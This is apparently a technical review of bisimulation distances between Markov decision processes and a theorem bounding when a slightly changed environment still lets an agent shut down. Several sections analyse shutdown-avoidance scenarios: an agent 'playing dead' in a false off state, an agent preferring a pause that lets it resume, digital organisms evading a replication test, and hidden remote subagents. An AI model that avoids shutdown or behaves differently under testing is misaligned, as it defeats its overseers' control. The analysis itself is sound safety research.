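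The slip, in which "work" leaves the agent running with probability 0.05, has a d_H of 0.0047, which satisfies the condition. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.11 on η, close to its true value of 0.1, and of 2.75 steps on the new expected stopping time. Direct calculation shows that a policy with regret below 0.05 after the slip works with probability at least 0.676 and stops after at most 1.56 steps on average. Its regret in the original MDP is below 0.046, so it is also 0.1-optimal there, as the theorem requires.

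The limit can be raised from 0.0064 to about 0.012. Only probability that moves to a slower state can lengthen the run, and at most η/2 can move this way, so the bound holds with η/2 in place of η.

However, both limits cover only the stopping time. If we know the distance but not what has changed, we also need to guarantee that an ε/2-optimal policy in M′ is ε-optimal in M. For the running example at ε = 0.1, the simulation lemma guarantees this only up to a d_H of about 0.00012, even if we use the fact that all values in M are between 0 and 1. The slip exceeds this limit, so we had to calculate the regrets directly to know that it is harmless.

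The tolerance falls quickly as N grows. The table gives it for c_T = 0.9, as a multiple of m.

| N | Largest η for one extra step | Largest d_H for one extra step | Largest d_H for a 10% longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.064m | 0.019m |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.0041m | 0.0041m |
| 100 | 0.000099 | 0.000045m | 0.00041m |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.00000045m | 0.000041m |

For large N, the tolerance for one extra step is proportional to 1/N². One factor of 1/N is unavoidable, because a longer run gives the change more chances to take effect. The other comes from allowing only one extra step however long the run is. A developer whose agents take 1,000 steps to stop would probably accept 1,100, and the tolerance for a 10% longer run falls only as 1/N.

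*Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2017) uses a similar bound for the longest expected time from any state to any other. If there are S states and this time is at most D, the time at most doubles when no transition probability changes by more than 1/(8DS²). With D = 100 and S = 100, that limit is about 0.0000001. The row bound allows 1/(2DS), or 0.00005, which is 400 times as much.

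Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted change may be extremely small. They explain this using the spectral radius ρ, the size of the largest eigenvalue of P, and expect N to be close to 1/(1 − ρ). They add that ρ may not change smoothly when two eigenvalues coincide. Suppose an agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stops, and a change makes it return from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.0001. The spectral radius rises from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times the change in probability, but the expected stopping time from state 1 rises only from 2 to 2.0002. This doesn't affect the row bound, because the bound doesn't use eigenvalues.

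Discounting the future less makes N larger and m smaller. With γ = 0.99, N is 12.1 and m is 0.01 in the running example. The tolerance for the stopping time drops to about 0.00003, while the slip now has a distance of 0.00052, about 17 times the tolerance. Yet a policy with a regret below 0.05 after the slip still stops within about 6 steps. The formula gives no guarantee here because it assumes the agent faces the full change at every step. But the slip matters only on steps when the agent works, and the slowest 0.1-optimal agent in the old MDP works on about one step in twelve. For that agent, the slip raises the expected stopping time only from 12.1 to 12.7.

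The size of m can also cause problems in larger MDPs, because m is the smallest distance between any two states that are not bisimilar, including states unrelated to shutdown. If two task states are almost identical, m is tiny and so is the tolerance. The theorem mentions isolation only for the safe set, but its proof requires every state of M₀ to be isolated from the others. The paper acknowledges this limitation. Its bound covers only changes small enough to leave a direct correspondence between the grouped states of the two MDPs, although the metric could compare MDPs that differ more.

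### Where the proof fails

As printed, the theorem does not require the safe set of M′ to be related to the safe set of M. If M′ is an exact copy of M but with an empty safe set, then d_H is zero, and the empty set is isolated because it has no states for others to be close to. All the conditions hold, but no agent can ever enter the safe set of M′. The same problem can arise with a nonempty safe set. If M has two different safe end states and only one of them is in the safe set of M′, an agent that goes to the other never "stops" in M′.

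We can easily correct this by requiring a state of M′ to be safe exactly when its counterpart in M₀ is safe. The merged MDP also has to respect the safe set, so no bisimulation class of M may contain both safe and unsafe states. For small d_H, isolation then follows, because states of M′ with different counterparts are at least m − 2d_H apart.

A second problem with the matching is that several states of M′ can share a counterpart, although each has only one. In the change from one queue to two, A is the counterpart of both A1 and A2. The intermediate MDP M₁ is supposed to copy its transition probabilities from M₀, where "wait" leads from A back to A. In M₁ this could mean staying in A1 or moving to A2, and the definition doesn't specify which. If M₁ keeps the agent in A1 while M′ moves it to A2, their transition rows differ by 2, the largest possible amount, even though the distance between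 the MDPs is zero.

The duality argument can't rule this out. It requires the dual value at A1 to be √δ higher than at A2, which is not permitted because both are at distance zero from A. The proof applies the argument to M′ and M₁ even though the one-to-one matching that the argument assumes does not exist. Near-copies cause the same difficulty as exact copies.

The most serious gap is in the merging step. The proof gives all bisimilar states the slowest state's action, and the resulting policy may not be ε-optimal. Suppose the pending state A is split into six copies, A1 to A6. In each copy, "work" gives a reward of 1 and leads to "off", while "wait" leads to the next copy, and from A6 back to A1. All six copies are at distance zero from A.

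Let ε = 0.9, and take a policy that waits in the first five copies and works in A6. Starting from A1, the agent waits five times and stops on the sixth step. It earns 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so its regret is 0.41. The agent takes longest to stop when it starts from A1, where it waits. If it acted in every copy as it does in A1, it would wait forever and earn nothing. Its regret would then be 1, so the policy would no longer be 0.9-optimal.

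If we allow only deterministic policies, this example disproves the theorem itself. In the original MDP, an agent that always works stops after one step, and an agent that always waits has a regret of 1. Every 0.9-optimal policy therefore stops after one step, so N = 1. The six-copy MDP is at distance zero from the original, and its safe set is 0.1 away from every other state, so the theorem implies that every policy with a regret below 0.45 stops within two steps. But the policy that waits five times has a regret of 0.41 and stops only after six steps.

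The paper's definition of a policy allows randomisation, although its proof uses notation for a policy that picks one action in each state. If policies can be randomised, the example does not undermine the result, because the original MDP already has very slow 0.9-optimal policies, which work with a small probability at every step. Its longest expected stopping time, (1 + 9ε)/(1 − ε), is N = 91 at ε = 0.9, far more than six.

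In this MDP, adding copies never makes the longest run longer if we allow randomised policies. For any arrangement of the copies, the expected number of steps after the first is at most 10/(1 − ε) times the agent's regret, if its regret is below ε in every copy. From this we recover the formula for a single pending state. The paper gives no such argument for MDPs in general, so the merging step remains unproved even with randomised policies.

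### What a repair needs

Defining M₁ more carefully can repair the matching. When an action in M₀ leads to some state with a certain probability, M₁ should divide that probability among the state's copies in the same proportions as M′ does. If M′ never moves to any of those copies, any division will do. In the two-queue example, "wait" then leads from A1 to A2 in M₁, as it does in M′.

With this definition, the rows of M₁ and M′ differ only in how much probability goes to each group of copies. Any transport plan must move the differing probability a distance of at least m − d_H, because each state of M′ is at least that far from every state of M₀ except its counterpart. The earlier bound on η therefore holds without a one-to-one matching. M₁ and M′ have the same states, so the simulation lemma applies. If d_H is small enough, every ε/2-optimal policy of M′ is ε-optimal in M₁, and its stopping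 times in the two MDPs are close.

The merging step remains. M₁ is bisimilar to M but may have more states, and we need to know how slow an ε-optimal policy can be in M₁. One solution is to consider only policies that act the same way in all copies of a state. Such a policy corresponds directly to a policy for M₀, so the number N that the developer found for M also applies in M₁. This solution only covers agents that cannot tell the copies apart, for example because they don't observe which queue a task is in.

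The other solution is to strengthen the assumption about the original MDP. An agent in the six-copy MDP behaves exactly like an agent in the original that counts how often it has waited. So we can require N to bound the stopping time of every policy with a memory, as long as the policy is ε-optimal from every combination of state and memory. M₁ is then M with a memory added, so the guarantee for M covers it. Zurek and colleagues distinguish policies that depend only on the current state from policies that depend on the whole history, and we would have to specify which kind N covers in a corrected theorem.

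Allowing policies with memory can raise N considerably. In the running example at ε = 0.9, a deterministic agent that counts can wait 21 times and stop on step 22 with a regret still below 0.9. This raises N for deterministic policies from 1 to 22, and the six-copy MDP no longer contradicts the theorem. For randomised policies, N stays at 91. The paper gives no way to calculate the larger N from the value for policies without memory, so a developer would have to work it out separately for other MDPs.

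## Small changes after which the agent never shuts down

The stopping-time theorem requires the safe set of the changed MDP to be isolated, meaning that no state outside it is too close to a state inside it. Gunter and colleagues show that the theorem fails without this condition by constructing an arbitrarily small change after which no agent ever reaches the safe set.

### Playing dead

One small change adds a state to an MDP whose safe set is a single absorbing state with no rewards. The new state closely resembles the safe state. All actions but one leave the agent there, and the remaining action returns it to a useful state with a small probability δ. Every transition that used to lead to the safe state now leads to the new one. An agent that enters the new state is "playing dead", because it appears to have shut down but can start again.

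In the running example, we can call the new state D. "Work" still gives a reward of 1 in A, but now leads to D. In D, "work" has no effect and "wait" returns the agent to A with probability 0.005. T is still in the model, but nothing leads to it. (In the published version, the action that allows escape also gives a reward of δ. The example works without it.)

Let x be the distance from D to T and y the distance from the new A to T. "Wait" determines x and "work" determines y, so

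x = 0.9 · (0.995x + 0.005y) and y = 0.1 + 0.9x

The solution is x = 0.0045 and y = 0.104. The old and new versions of A are 0.9x = 0.0040 apart, and the old state closest to D is T, so d_H = 0.0045. This is slightly less than the 0.0047 for the slip, even though the slip delays an agent that always works by only about 0.05 steps on average, while the new change keeps the agent from ever reaching T.

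If the return probability is q instead of 0.005, the distance is 0.9q / (1 + 0.9q). This tends to zero with q, but T remains unreachable however small q is.

Gunter and colleagues bound the distance between the two resting states by δ / (1 − γ + γδ), which is 0.048 for δ = 0.005. The bound is loose because it assumes that the agent returns to a state at the maximum distance of 1 from T, while A is only 0.104 from T. Their bound for the whole MDP is proportional to N as well as δ, but N isn't needed. Every state except D differs from its old version only because some probability now goes to D instead of T, and discounting reduces this effect at every step. The distance between D and T is therefore an upper bound on d_H.

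The optimal agent in the new MDP works, rests in D for 200 steps on average, then returns to A and works again. Over 10,000 steps it returns to A about 50 times. Gunter and colleagues call this deceptive, since the agent follows the same path as before and then seems to have stopped. But an agent that works once and then stays in D for good loses at most 0.045, so it is still 0.05-optimal. It counts as unsafe only because the modeller hasn't put D in the safe set.

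### When shutdown is one action away

The construction proves that the theorem needs an extra condition, but it is weak evidence about what agents prefer. No policy can get from A to T, so even an agent that tried to shut down would fail.

In a variant of the example, the original MDP has two ways of finishing a task, "finish" and "pause", which both give a reward of 1 and lead to T. The change affects only "pause", which now leads to D. As before, "wait" returns the agent from D to A with probability 0.005, and the other actions leave it in D. The distance d_H is again 0.0045.

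Now the agent can shut down in one step, which is worth 1. "Pause" is worth 1.04, because the agent may later return to A and collect another reward. The optimal agent therefore always chooses "pause" and never reaches T. Every deterministic policy with a regret below 0.04 does the same. An agent that randomises may eventually reach T, but there is no limit on how long it takes. If it chooses "finish" one time in a hundred, it loses 0.0004 and takes 19,900 steps on average to reach T. The changed MDP is thus not (N, ε)-safe for any N or ε, whereas in the original every 0.1-optimal policy stopped within 2.11 steps.

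The advantage of "pause" is about 8.1q for small q, so it shrinks with the distance but stays positive for every q > 0. The two actions were tied in the original MDP, so even the slightest advantage breaks the tie. The value bound still holds, but it guarantees only that the agent gains little by avoiding shutdown, and an agent that takes every small gain will still avoid it.

Gunter and colleagues compare this behaviour with that of digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve inside a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes an experiment in which Ofria tried to stop evolution from raising the organisms' replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. The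 rates stayed constant at first but later rose, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some organisms still passed the test by performing the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. In the end, he tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, during the run, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

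The comparison holds only in part. The organisms responded differently to the test and to normal conditions, while the agent in the example follows an optimal policy in each MDP and does not need to recognise a test. In both cases, inactivity during a test does not show that the activity has ended permanently.

### What the isolation condition excludes

To cover this change, the theorem's limit δ on d_H must be just above 0.0045, so safe and unsafe states must be about 0.067 (√δ) apart. D is only 0.0045 from T, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply. After the slip, the only unsafe state is 0.105 from "off", so the condition holds.

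In the running example, the condition detects D only because T is still listed in the changed MDP. Nothing leads to T any more, so a modeller might reasonably delete it. The safe set would then be empty and therefore isolated, as in the earlier counterexample to the printed theorem. The distance d_H would still be 0.0045, because D would be the nearest counterpart of the old T. The correction proposed earlier requires a state to be safe exactly when its counterpart is, which rules out D whether or not T is listed.

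The theorem requires the safe set to be isolated only in the changed MDP, although Gunter and colleagues write in their discussion of playing dead that it must be isolated in both. The original MDP needs no separate condition because δ may depend on that MDP. Once its safe and unsafe states are known to be some distance apart, δ can be chosen small enough for that distance.

This requires knowledge of the deployment MDP, which is the one the developer knows least. A small d_H can't replace the check, since the slip and playing dead have almost the same d_H. A short period of observation wouldn't be enough either, because an agent waiting in D has only a 39% chance of returning within 100 steps, and it takes about 600 steps for the chance to reach 95%. If the agent chose "work" in D during the test, it would never return, however long the test lasted.

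The theorem is most useful when a developer knows only that the deployment environment is close to the test environment, but such a developer usually cannot confirm isolation. A developer who knew the rewards and transitions of the changed MDP well enough to check isolation could often work out its stopping times directly, without the theorem.

### Adding a safety label

T and D are close under d because neither gives a reward, both keep the agent in place for a long time, and d does not depend on the safe set. The natural remedy is to label each state as safe or unsafe, set the distance between states with different labels to 1, and otherwise use the old formula.

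The equation still has exactly one solution, because each round of the iteration shrinks differences as before. The value bound also survives, since the labels can only raise distances. The results for the running example are:

| Change | d_H without labels | d_H with labels |
|---|---|---|
| One queue becomes two | 0 | 0 |
| Slip | 0.0047 | 0.045 |
| Playing dead, D labelled unsafe | 0.0045 | 1 |
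| Playing dead, D labelled safe | 0.0045 | 0.043 |

With correct labels, playing dead is the largest possible change. The distance for the slip rises about tenfold, but the slip stays within the tolerance for the stopping time, because the distance between A and T sets that tolerance and also rises about tenfold. Isolation now holds automatically, because every safe state is at distance 1 from every unsafe one. Deleting T no longer helps either, because the old T would then be at distance at least 1 from every remaining state.

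As the last row of the table shows, if the modeller labels D safe by mistake, playing dead again looks like a slightly smaller change than the slip. By definition, the agent can't leave a safe state, so a correct transition table would expose the error. But if the modeller has recorded a return probability of 0.005 as zero, the transition table will also wrongly show that the agent can't leave D.

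Some labels depend on facts that are harder to establish than a transition probability. Gunter and colleagues suggest that a modeller could count the agent as safely shut down only if it has created no remote subagents, but they say this may be difficult to quantify in practice. The person assigning the labels might not be able to tell whether an agent that is off has a copy running elsewhere.

Adding a label to the metric also doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The developer can see that D is different, but the agent still prefers "pause" by 0.04. Changing the rewards would affect both the metric and the agent. If the agent received 0.1 for every step in T and nothing in D, T would be worth 1, and the agent would prefer "finish" by about 0.83. The distance between D and T would also rise to about 0.10, even without labels. But the labelling problem would remain, because whatever assigns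 the reward would have to distinguish T from D.

### Shutdown by chance

A small change can also make an unsafe MDP count as safe. Gunter and colleagues point out that any MDP counts as safe if we change every transition to include a 1/N chance of moving to the safe set. The mean time to shutdown is then at most N, whatever the agent does, and the change is small when N is large.

Suppose that "work" gives a reward of 1 and immediately brings up the next task, so the agent stays in A and never stops. Its value is 10. If we add a 1/1,000 chance of switching off at every step, the distance between the old and new MDPs is only 0.0089 and the value falls only to 9.91, but the expected stopping time drops from infinity to 1,000 steps. The new MDP is (1000, ε)-safe for every ε, even though the agent behaves as it did before and stops only by chance. Gunter and colleagues comment that a small chance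 of shutdown at every step is not generally considered an adequate solution to AI safety.

The asymmetry concerns the set of pairs (N, ε) for which an MDP is safe. As the MDP changes, this set of pairs can grow suddenly but can shrink only gradually, provided that the safe set stays isolated. The random shutdowns are consistent with the theorem because they are a sudden gain, whereas playing dead would be a sudden loss, so the theorem has to exclude it.

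The same pair of MDPs, taken in reverse order, also seems to give a sudden loss of safety. Suppose the developer tests the agent in an environment where random power cuts stop it after 1,000 steps on average, then deploys it where there are none. The distance is still 0.0089 and T is far from A in both MDPs, but the agent now runs for ever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the permitted δ depends on the MDP that the developer studied, and it is extremely small when safety comes from rare accidents. For N = 1,000, the explicit bound on the stopping time allows a distance of about 0.00000045, some 20,000 times smaller than 0.0089.

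### Distances without discounting

In both examples, a transition with a tiny probability determines what happens in the long run. In one it leads from D back to A, and in the other from the running state to "off". Research on labelled Markov chains has examined this kind of jump in long-run behaviour in detail. These chains have no actions or rewards, but every state has a label. An MDP becomes one when we fix the agent's policy and label each state, for instance as "running" or "off".

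The usual distance between two states of these chains is 1 if their labels differ. Otherwise it is the optimal transport distance between their next-state distributions, with no discount. This equation can have several solutions, and the distance is the smallest one. It equals the probability that the labels of two runs, one from each state, ever differ when their random moves are linked to make that probability as small as possible.

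*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states labelled "heads". The first never changes. The second moves to a "tails" state with probability ε at each step. At ε = 0 the two are bisimilar, so their distance is 0. For any positive ε, the second is certain to reach "tails" eventually, and the distance is 1.

T and D behave the same way if we label both "off", label A "running", and let the agent wait in D. The next table gives the distance between them in this labelled version, with and without a discount factor.

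| Return probability | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.999 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 0.047 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00045 | 0.0049 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we interpret one minus the discount factor as the chance that the interaction ends at each step, each entry is the probability that the agent returns to A before the interaction ends. With any discounting, this probability tends to zero as the per-step return probability does. If there is no discounting, the interaction never ends, so any positive per-step return probability ensures that the agent eventually returns.

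The continuity comes from the shrinking argument that made d unique. *A Complete Quantitative Deduction System for the Bisimilarity Distance on Markov Chains* (2017) notes that this argument also applies to these chains when the discount factor λ is below 1. So if a change in the transitions alters the result of one round by at most r, it alters the final distance by at most r/(1 − λ), a bound that becomes infinite at λ = 1. For a return probability of 0.005 and λ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 × 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.045, close to the true value of 0.043.

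For shutdown, the undiscounted distance distinguishes the two changes, which d does not. Suppose an agent works in A and waits everywhere else. With the slip, the distance between the old and new versions of A is 0.05, the chance that the agent fails to switch off on its first attempt. With playing dead, the distance is 1.

The same sensitivity makes this distance a poor measure of how well one model approximates another. Fatmi and colleagues compare a fair coin with a slightly biased one, each tossed forever. The distance between the coins is 1 however small the bias, because infinitely many tosses are certain to reveal it. Many good models with transition probabilities estimated from data would therefore be at the maximum distance from the true model.

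Jaeger, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes*, describe a conflict between two requirements for a distance between Markov processes. As a model improves, its distance from the true system should tend to zero. A small distance should also guarantee that properties such as "the system eventually stops" have nearly the same probability in both. They prove that the discounted bisimulation distance meets only the first requirement and the undiscounted one meets only the second.

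In the example of the second failure, two systems behave identically for k steps and then produce a signal with different probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of ever seeing the signal differs by 0.8 for every k. But with a discount factor of 0.9 and k = 50, the distance between the systems is only about 0.004.

Jaeger and colleagues also prove that no distance can both meet the first requirement and guarantee that the probabilities of all properties are close using a single threshold. If the threshold may depend on the property, a weighted average of the differences in probability over all properties meets both requirements. But its values depend on the weights, and in practice it can only be approximated from a sample of properties.

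Even this compromise would not cover playing dead, because Jaeger and colleagues apply the first requirement only to changes that add no new transitions, and both the return from D and the random shutdowns add them. They explain the restriction with a repeatedly tossed coin that lands on tails with probability ε. The probability of eventually seeing tails is 0 if ε is 0 but 1 if ε is positive, so a distance that tends to zero with ε can't limit the difference in that probability. By the same reasoning, no distance that tends to zero with the probability of a leak can detect playing dead.

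Fatmi and colleagues instead ask for which pairs of states a small change can make the distance jump. They call two states robustly bisimilar if their runs can be linked so that they are certain to reach the same state at the same time, with matching labels until then. After that, the linked runs stay together, so a small change elsewhere in the chain affects both alike. In 2025 they proved that the distance between such states stays small under any small enough change. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) proved the converse in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*: if two bisimilar states are not robustly bisimilar, arbitrarily small changes can make their distance jump. They also extended the analysis to states that are not bisimilar, with a test that runs in polynomial time. In their experiments, the test added little to the time needed to compute the distance.

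If the agent always works, queues A1 and A2 pass the test because both lead to state T on the next step. Two separate "off" states fail, even if the agent can't leave either one in the model, because an agent that starts in one never reaches the same state as an agent that starts in the other. Merging the two "off" states would be unsafe if the probabilities were at all uncertain.

A state of the test MDP and a state of the deployment MDP can never be robustly bisimilar, because the two MDPs share no states and their runs can never meet. This is true even for T and an exact copy of it. If the copy instead has a chance of restarting the agent that is too small for anyone to have measured, the undiscounted distance between the two "off" states is 1.

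## Computing and estimating the distance

A developer who relies on the stopping-time bound must know that the distance between the two MDPs is below a limit, so a safety argument needs an upper bound on the true distance. An estimate that is too low can make an unsafe change look acceptable, while one that is somewhat too high only makes the test stricter.

### The exact algorithm

As with d, we compute the cross-model distance d′ by applying its equation repeatedly, starting from zero. We store the results in a table with a row for each state of M₁ and a column for each state of M₂. In each round, we solve one transport problem for each pair of states and each action, using the previous round's entries as the transport costs.

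The entries never decrease, so if we stop early they can be too low. After one round of the slip example, the entry for the two pending states, A and A′, is zero, because the algorithm has compared only the rewards. There are three ways to turn the entries into upper bounds:

- We can add the largest error possible after n rounds, which is c_T to the power n. Tao and colleagues prove the equivalent limit for two MDPs.
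- We can start with every entry at 1 instead of 0. The entries then only fall, and never below the true distances.
- We can use the largest change in the last round. Later changes shrink by at least the factor c_T each round, so together they add at most c_T/(1 − c_T) times the last change, which is nine times when c_T = 0.9.

The true distance between A and A′ is 0.00471. The table compares the unfinished entries with two of the upper bounds:

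| Rounds | Starting from 0 | Starting from 0, plus nine times the last change | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.045 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.00470 | 0.0065 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.00471 | 0.0048 | 0.66 |
| 61 | 0.00471 | 0.0047 | 0.0063 |

In this example, the stopping-time argument works for distances up to 0.0064. With the last-change rule, it takes four rounds to show that the slip is within this limit, compared with 61 rounds when starting from 1.

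The algorithm in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* stops once no entry changes by more than a chosen threshold, and returns the entries without correcting for the remaining error. With γ = 0.9, they can be too low by nine times the threshold, so a developer who needs an upper bound can add that amount.

Checking an upper bound is easier than computing the distance. If one round raises none of the entries in a table, every entry is at least the true distance, because further rounds can't raise them either and the entries converge to d′. For the slip, suppose we guess 0.005 for A and A′, 0.105 for T and A′, 0.1 for A and T′, and 0 for T and T′. One round lowers the first two to 0.0047 and 0.1047 and leaves the others unchanged, so all four guesses are valid upper bounds. The check works wherever the guesses come from. It doesn't require optimal transport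 plans, since a table that passes with suboptimal plans would also pass with optimal ones. But it does require the true rewards and transition probabilities, or reliable limits on them.

### How long it takes

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives a running time proportional to |A| · |S|⁴ · log|S| for each round, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. This assumes that Orlin's algorithm solves one transport problem in about |S|² · log|S| operations, which looks too low. The algorithm solves about |S| · log|S| shortest-path problems, and each takes about |S|² operations if probability can move between any two states, so one transport problem takes about |S|³ · log|S| operations.

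The difference matters for a large model. For two MDPs with 1,000 states and 10 actions each, c_T = 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01, the algorithm needs 44 rounds. With a million pairs of states and 10 actions, it solves 440 million transport problems over those rounds. By the paper's figure, this takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 51 days at a billion operations per second. By the corrected figure, it takes 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 139 years. Both counts ignore constant factors.

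Most practical models need less computation than this. If each action can lead to at most ten states, each transport problem is much smaller, and by the same count the computation takes about 24 minutes. If every transition is deterministic, the algorithm has nothing to optimise, because the transport cost is just the distance between the two next states, which it can look up. The whole computation then takes 440 million lookups, or less than a second. Castro's 2019 paper on scalable methods concentrated on the deterministic case.

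The total variation metric from the grid experiment is an upper bound on d that takes about |A| · |S|³ operations to compute. In the 2004 experiments, it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute than d. But for the slip it gives a distance of 0.9, because "wait" keeps the agent in A in one MDP and in A′ in the other, and these states are not bisimilar. The bound is valid but far too high to show that the slip is harmless.

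### Linking two whole runs

Faster methods exist for Markov chains, where the policy is fixed. In *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) show that the bisimulation metric between two such chains is an optimal transport distance. It is the smallest expected discounted difference in reward between two runs, one from each chain, over all ways of linking their random moves such that neither run's next move depends on the other run's future.

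The standard algorithm solves every transport problem exactly in every round, even though the costs are still changing. Calo and colleagues' method, Sinkhorn Value Iteration, instead keeps a provisional plan for each pair of states. Each round shifts probability towards lower-cost pairs of next states, then rescales the plans to match one chain's transition probabilities, alternating between the two chains. At the end, it adjusts the plans to match both chains and calculates their total cost.

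This final cost is never below the true distance, because the true distance is the cost of the best plans. So the method gives an upper bound even if we stop it early. The same idea works with actions. We can fix any valid plan for each pair of states and each action, then find the choice of actions that maximizes the total cost. This is an ordinary MDP problem, and its solution passes the one-round check, so it is an upper bound on d′.

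The proved convergence rate has little practical use. For two chains with 1,000 states each, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.01 only after about 45 billion rounds. It also assumes that each round solves certain equations exactly. In a test on a grid of four connected rooms with γ = 0.95, a single approximate step per round worked about as well as many.

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the shortcut of setting the transport costs in advance, instead of recomputing them, produces a different distance from the bisimulation metric. This distance can be too low. For example, if we fixed the cost between "off" and "pending" at 0.01 and the cost between the two pending states at zero, the slip would get a distance of 0.00045, less than a tenth of the true one.

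### Estimating the distance from samples

For a real deployment environment, a developer usually has only a log of transitions. The simplest approach is to count how often each next state follows each action, treat these frequencies as probabilities, and compute the distance from them.

For a single transport problem with known costs, estimating the distance from samples gives too high a value on average. Suppose we toss two fair coins 100 times each, and heads and tails are at distance 1. The true distance between the coins is zero, but the two counts of heads will usually differ, so the estimated distance averages about 0.056. In the full algorithm, however, the costs are also estimates, and errors in them tend to lower the result, because minimising the total cost favours routes whose costs happen to be underestimated. The final estimate is therefore not guaranteed to be too high, even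 on average.

A single estimate can also miss a rare transition. If the log contains 100 uses of "wait" in D, the state in which the agent plays dead, there is a 61% chance that none of them leads back to A. In that case, the estimated distance between D and the true "off" state is zero.

To get an upper bound, we need a margin of error that holds with high probability. Tao and colleagues' formula for the number of samples of each action in each state has the same form as the one for learning a near-optimal policy, but with (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)⁶. The error in the distance stays below ε with probability 1 − α if

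K ≥ ln(2/α) · γ² · R̄² · n² / (2ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

Here n is the number of states and R̄ is the largest reward. Without the weight c_R, an error of ε = 0.1 at γ = 0.9 corresponds to 0.01 in d′. For n = 2, R̄ = 1 and α = 0.05, the formula requires about 6 million samples of each action in each state, and this rises to 1.5 trillion for n = 1,000.

The proof has a gap, because it bounds the error of each transition probability separately, while the result needs all of them to be accurate at once. The usual correction divides α by the number of probabilities. Two MDPs with 1,000 states and 10 actions each have 20 million transition probabilities in total, so the correction raises the requirement to about 8.3 trillion samples.

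A different argument reduces the number of samples required. The total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions is the largest error in the probability of any set of next states. If we apply the same statistical inequality (Hoeffding's) to each of the 2ⁿ possible sets, the required number of samples grows roughly with n instead of n². For the 1,000-state models, it is about 1.1 billion.

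Even this is a worst case, and a developer who knows which probabilities are uncertain can need far fewer samples. To show that the slip is within the limit of 0.0064, we need an error of at most 0.0017, for which Tao and colleagues' formula requires about 200 million samples even with two states. But if we already know that only the chance of "work" failing is uncertain, the distance stays within the limit as long as this chance is below about 0.067. If "work" fails in 5% of the trials, a little over 5,000 trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below that threshold.

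*Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the distance between two Markov chains without first building a model of either. Its algorithm, SOMCOT, updates the estimate after observing one transition from each chain. To guarantee an estimate within ε of the true distance for chains with n states each, it needs on the order of 2n³/ε² updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, and each update takes about n⁴ operations. For 1,000 states, a single update would take about a trillion operations. The estimate may be up to ε too low, so we have to add ε to get an upper bound.

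*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) uses SOMCOT to tune a simulator. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the simulator's distance from the real system and adjusting the simulator's parameters to reduce it. This is useful for improving a simulator, but the final estimate is likely to be too low, because the simulator with the smallest estimated distance among many will often be one whose distance the algorithm has underestimated. A developer should therefore measure the distance again on data not used for tuning.

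### Merging similar states

Letting one representative stand for a group of similar states also saves time. Using 50 representatives in place of 1,000 states would cut the calculation from 139 years to about 13 minutes.

Merging states adds its own error. Tao and colleagues prove that if every state in the first MDP is within σ₁ of its representative, and every state in the second is within σ₂, merging changes the distance between any two states by at most (σ₁ + σ₂)/(1 − γ). Within a single MDP, where σ₁ = σ₂ = σ, this bound is 20σ at γ = 0.9, compared with 58σ for the earlier bound by Ferns and co-workers. To get an upper bound on the distance, we add this error to the computed value. But if σ₁ and σ₂ are both 0.001, the error can be 0.02, which is three times the tolerance in the running example.

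These limits apply only if every state has a representative. The practical algorithm in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* keeps only the states with enough samples in the log, discards every recorded transition into or out of the others, and estimates the probabilities from what remains. This is reasonable for ranking simulators, which is how the researchers used it in their test on a wireless network. For shutdown, it could hide the problem the developer is looking for. If the agent can leave an apparent "off" state through a state it rarely visits, the algorithm may delete those transitions before computing the distance.

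### Distances that neural networks learn

An agent that sees camera images has far too many possible observations for a table. Deep reinforcement learning systems therefore use a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each observation into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between two lists is close to the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the next lists. Researchers mainly want a representation that ignores irrelevant details, such as a moving background.

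Most of these methods replace the maximum over actions with an average over the current policy's actions. Even if we compute it exactly, this policy-dependent distance can be lower or higher than d, so it is not an upper bound on d. For an agent that always waits, the distance between A and T is zero because the agent never receives a reward in either, while d is 0.1. In the two-queue example, the distance between the queues is 0.19 for an agent that works in A1 and waits in A2, while d is zero.

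The methods also avoid solving transport problems. Some model the next list as a Gaussian distribution, for which a related distance has a simple formula. MICo, the method of Castro and colleagues, draws the two next states independently and averages the distance between them. Independent draws are a valid transport plan but often not the one that minimises the average distance, so the exact MICo distance is never below the policy-dependent distance. However, a state can have a positive MICo distance from itself. If the agent always works, A′ is 0.0090 from itself after the slip, almost twice its distance from the old A.

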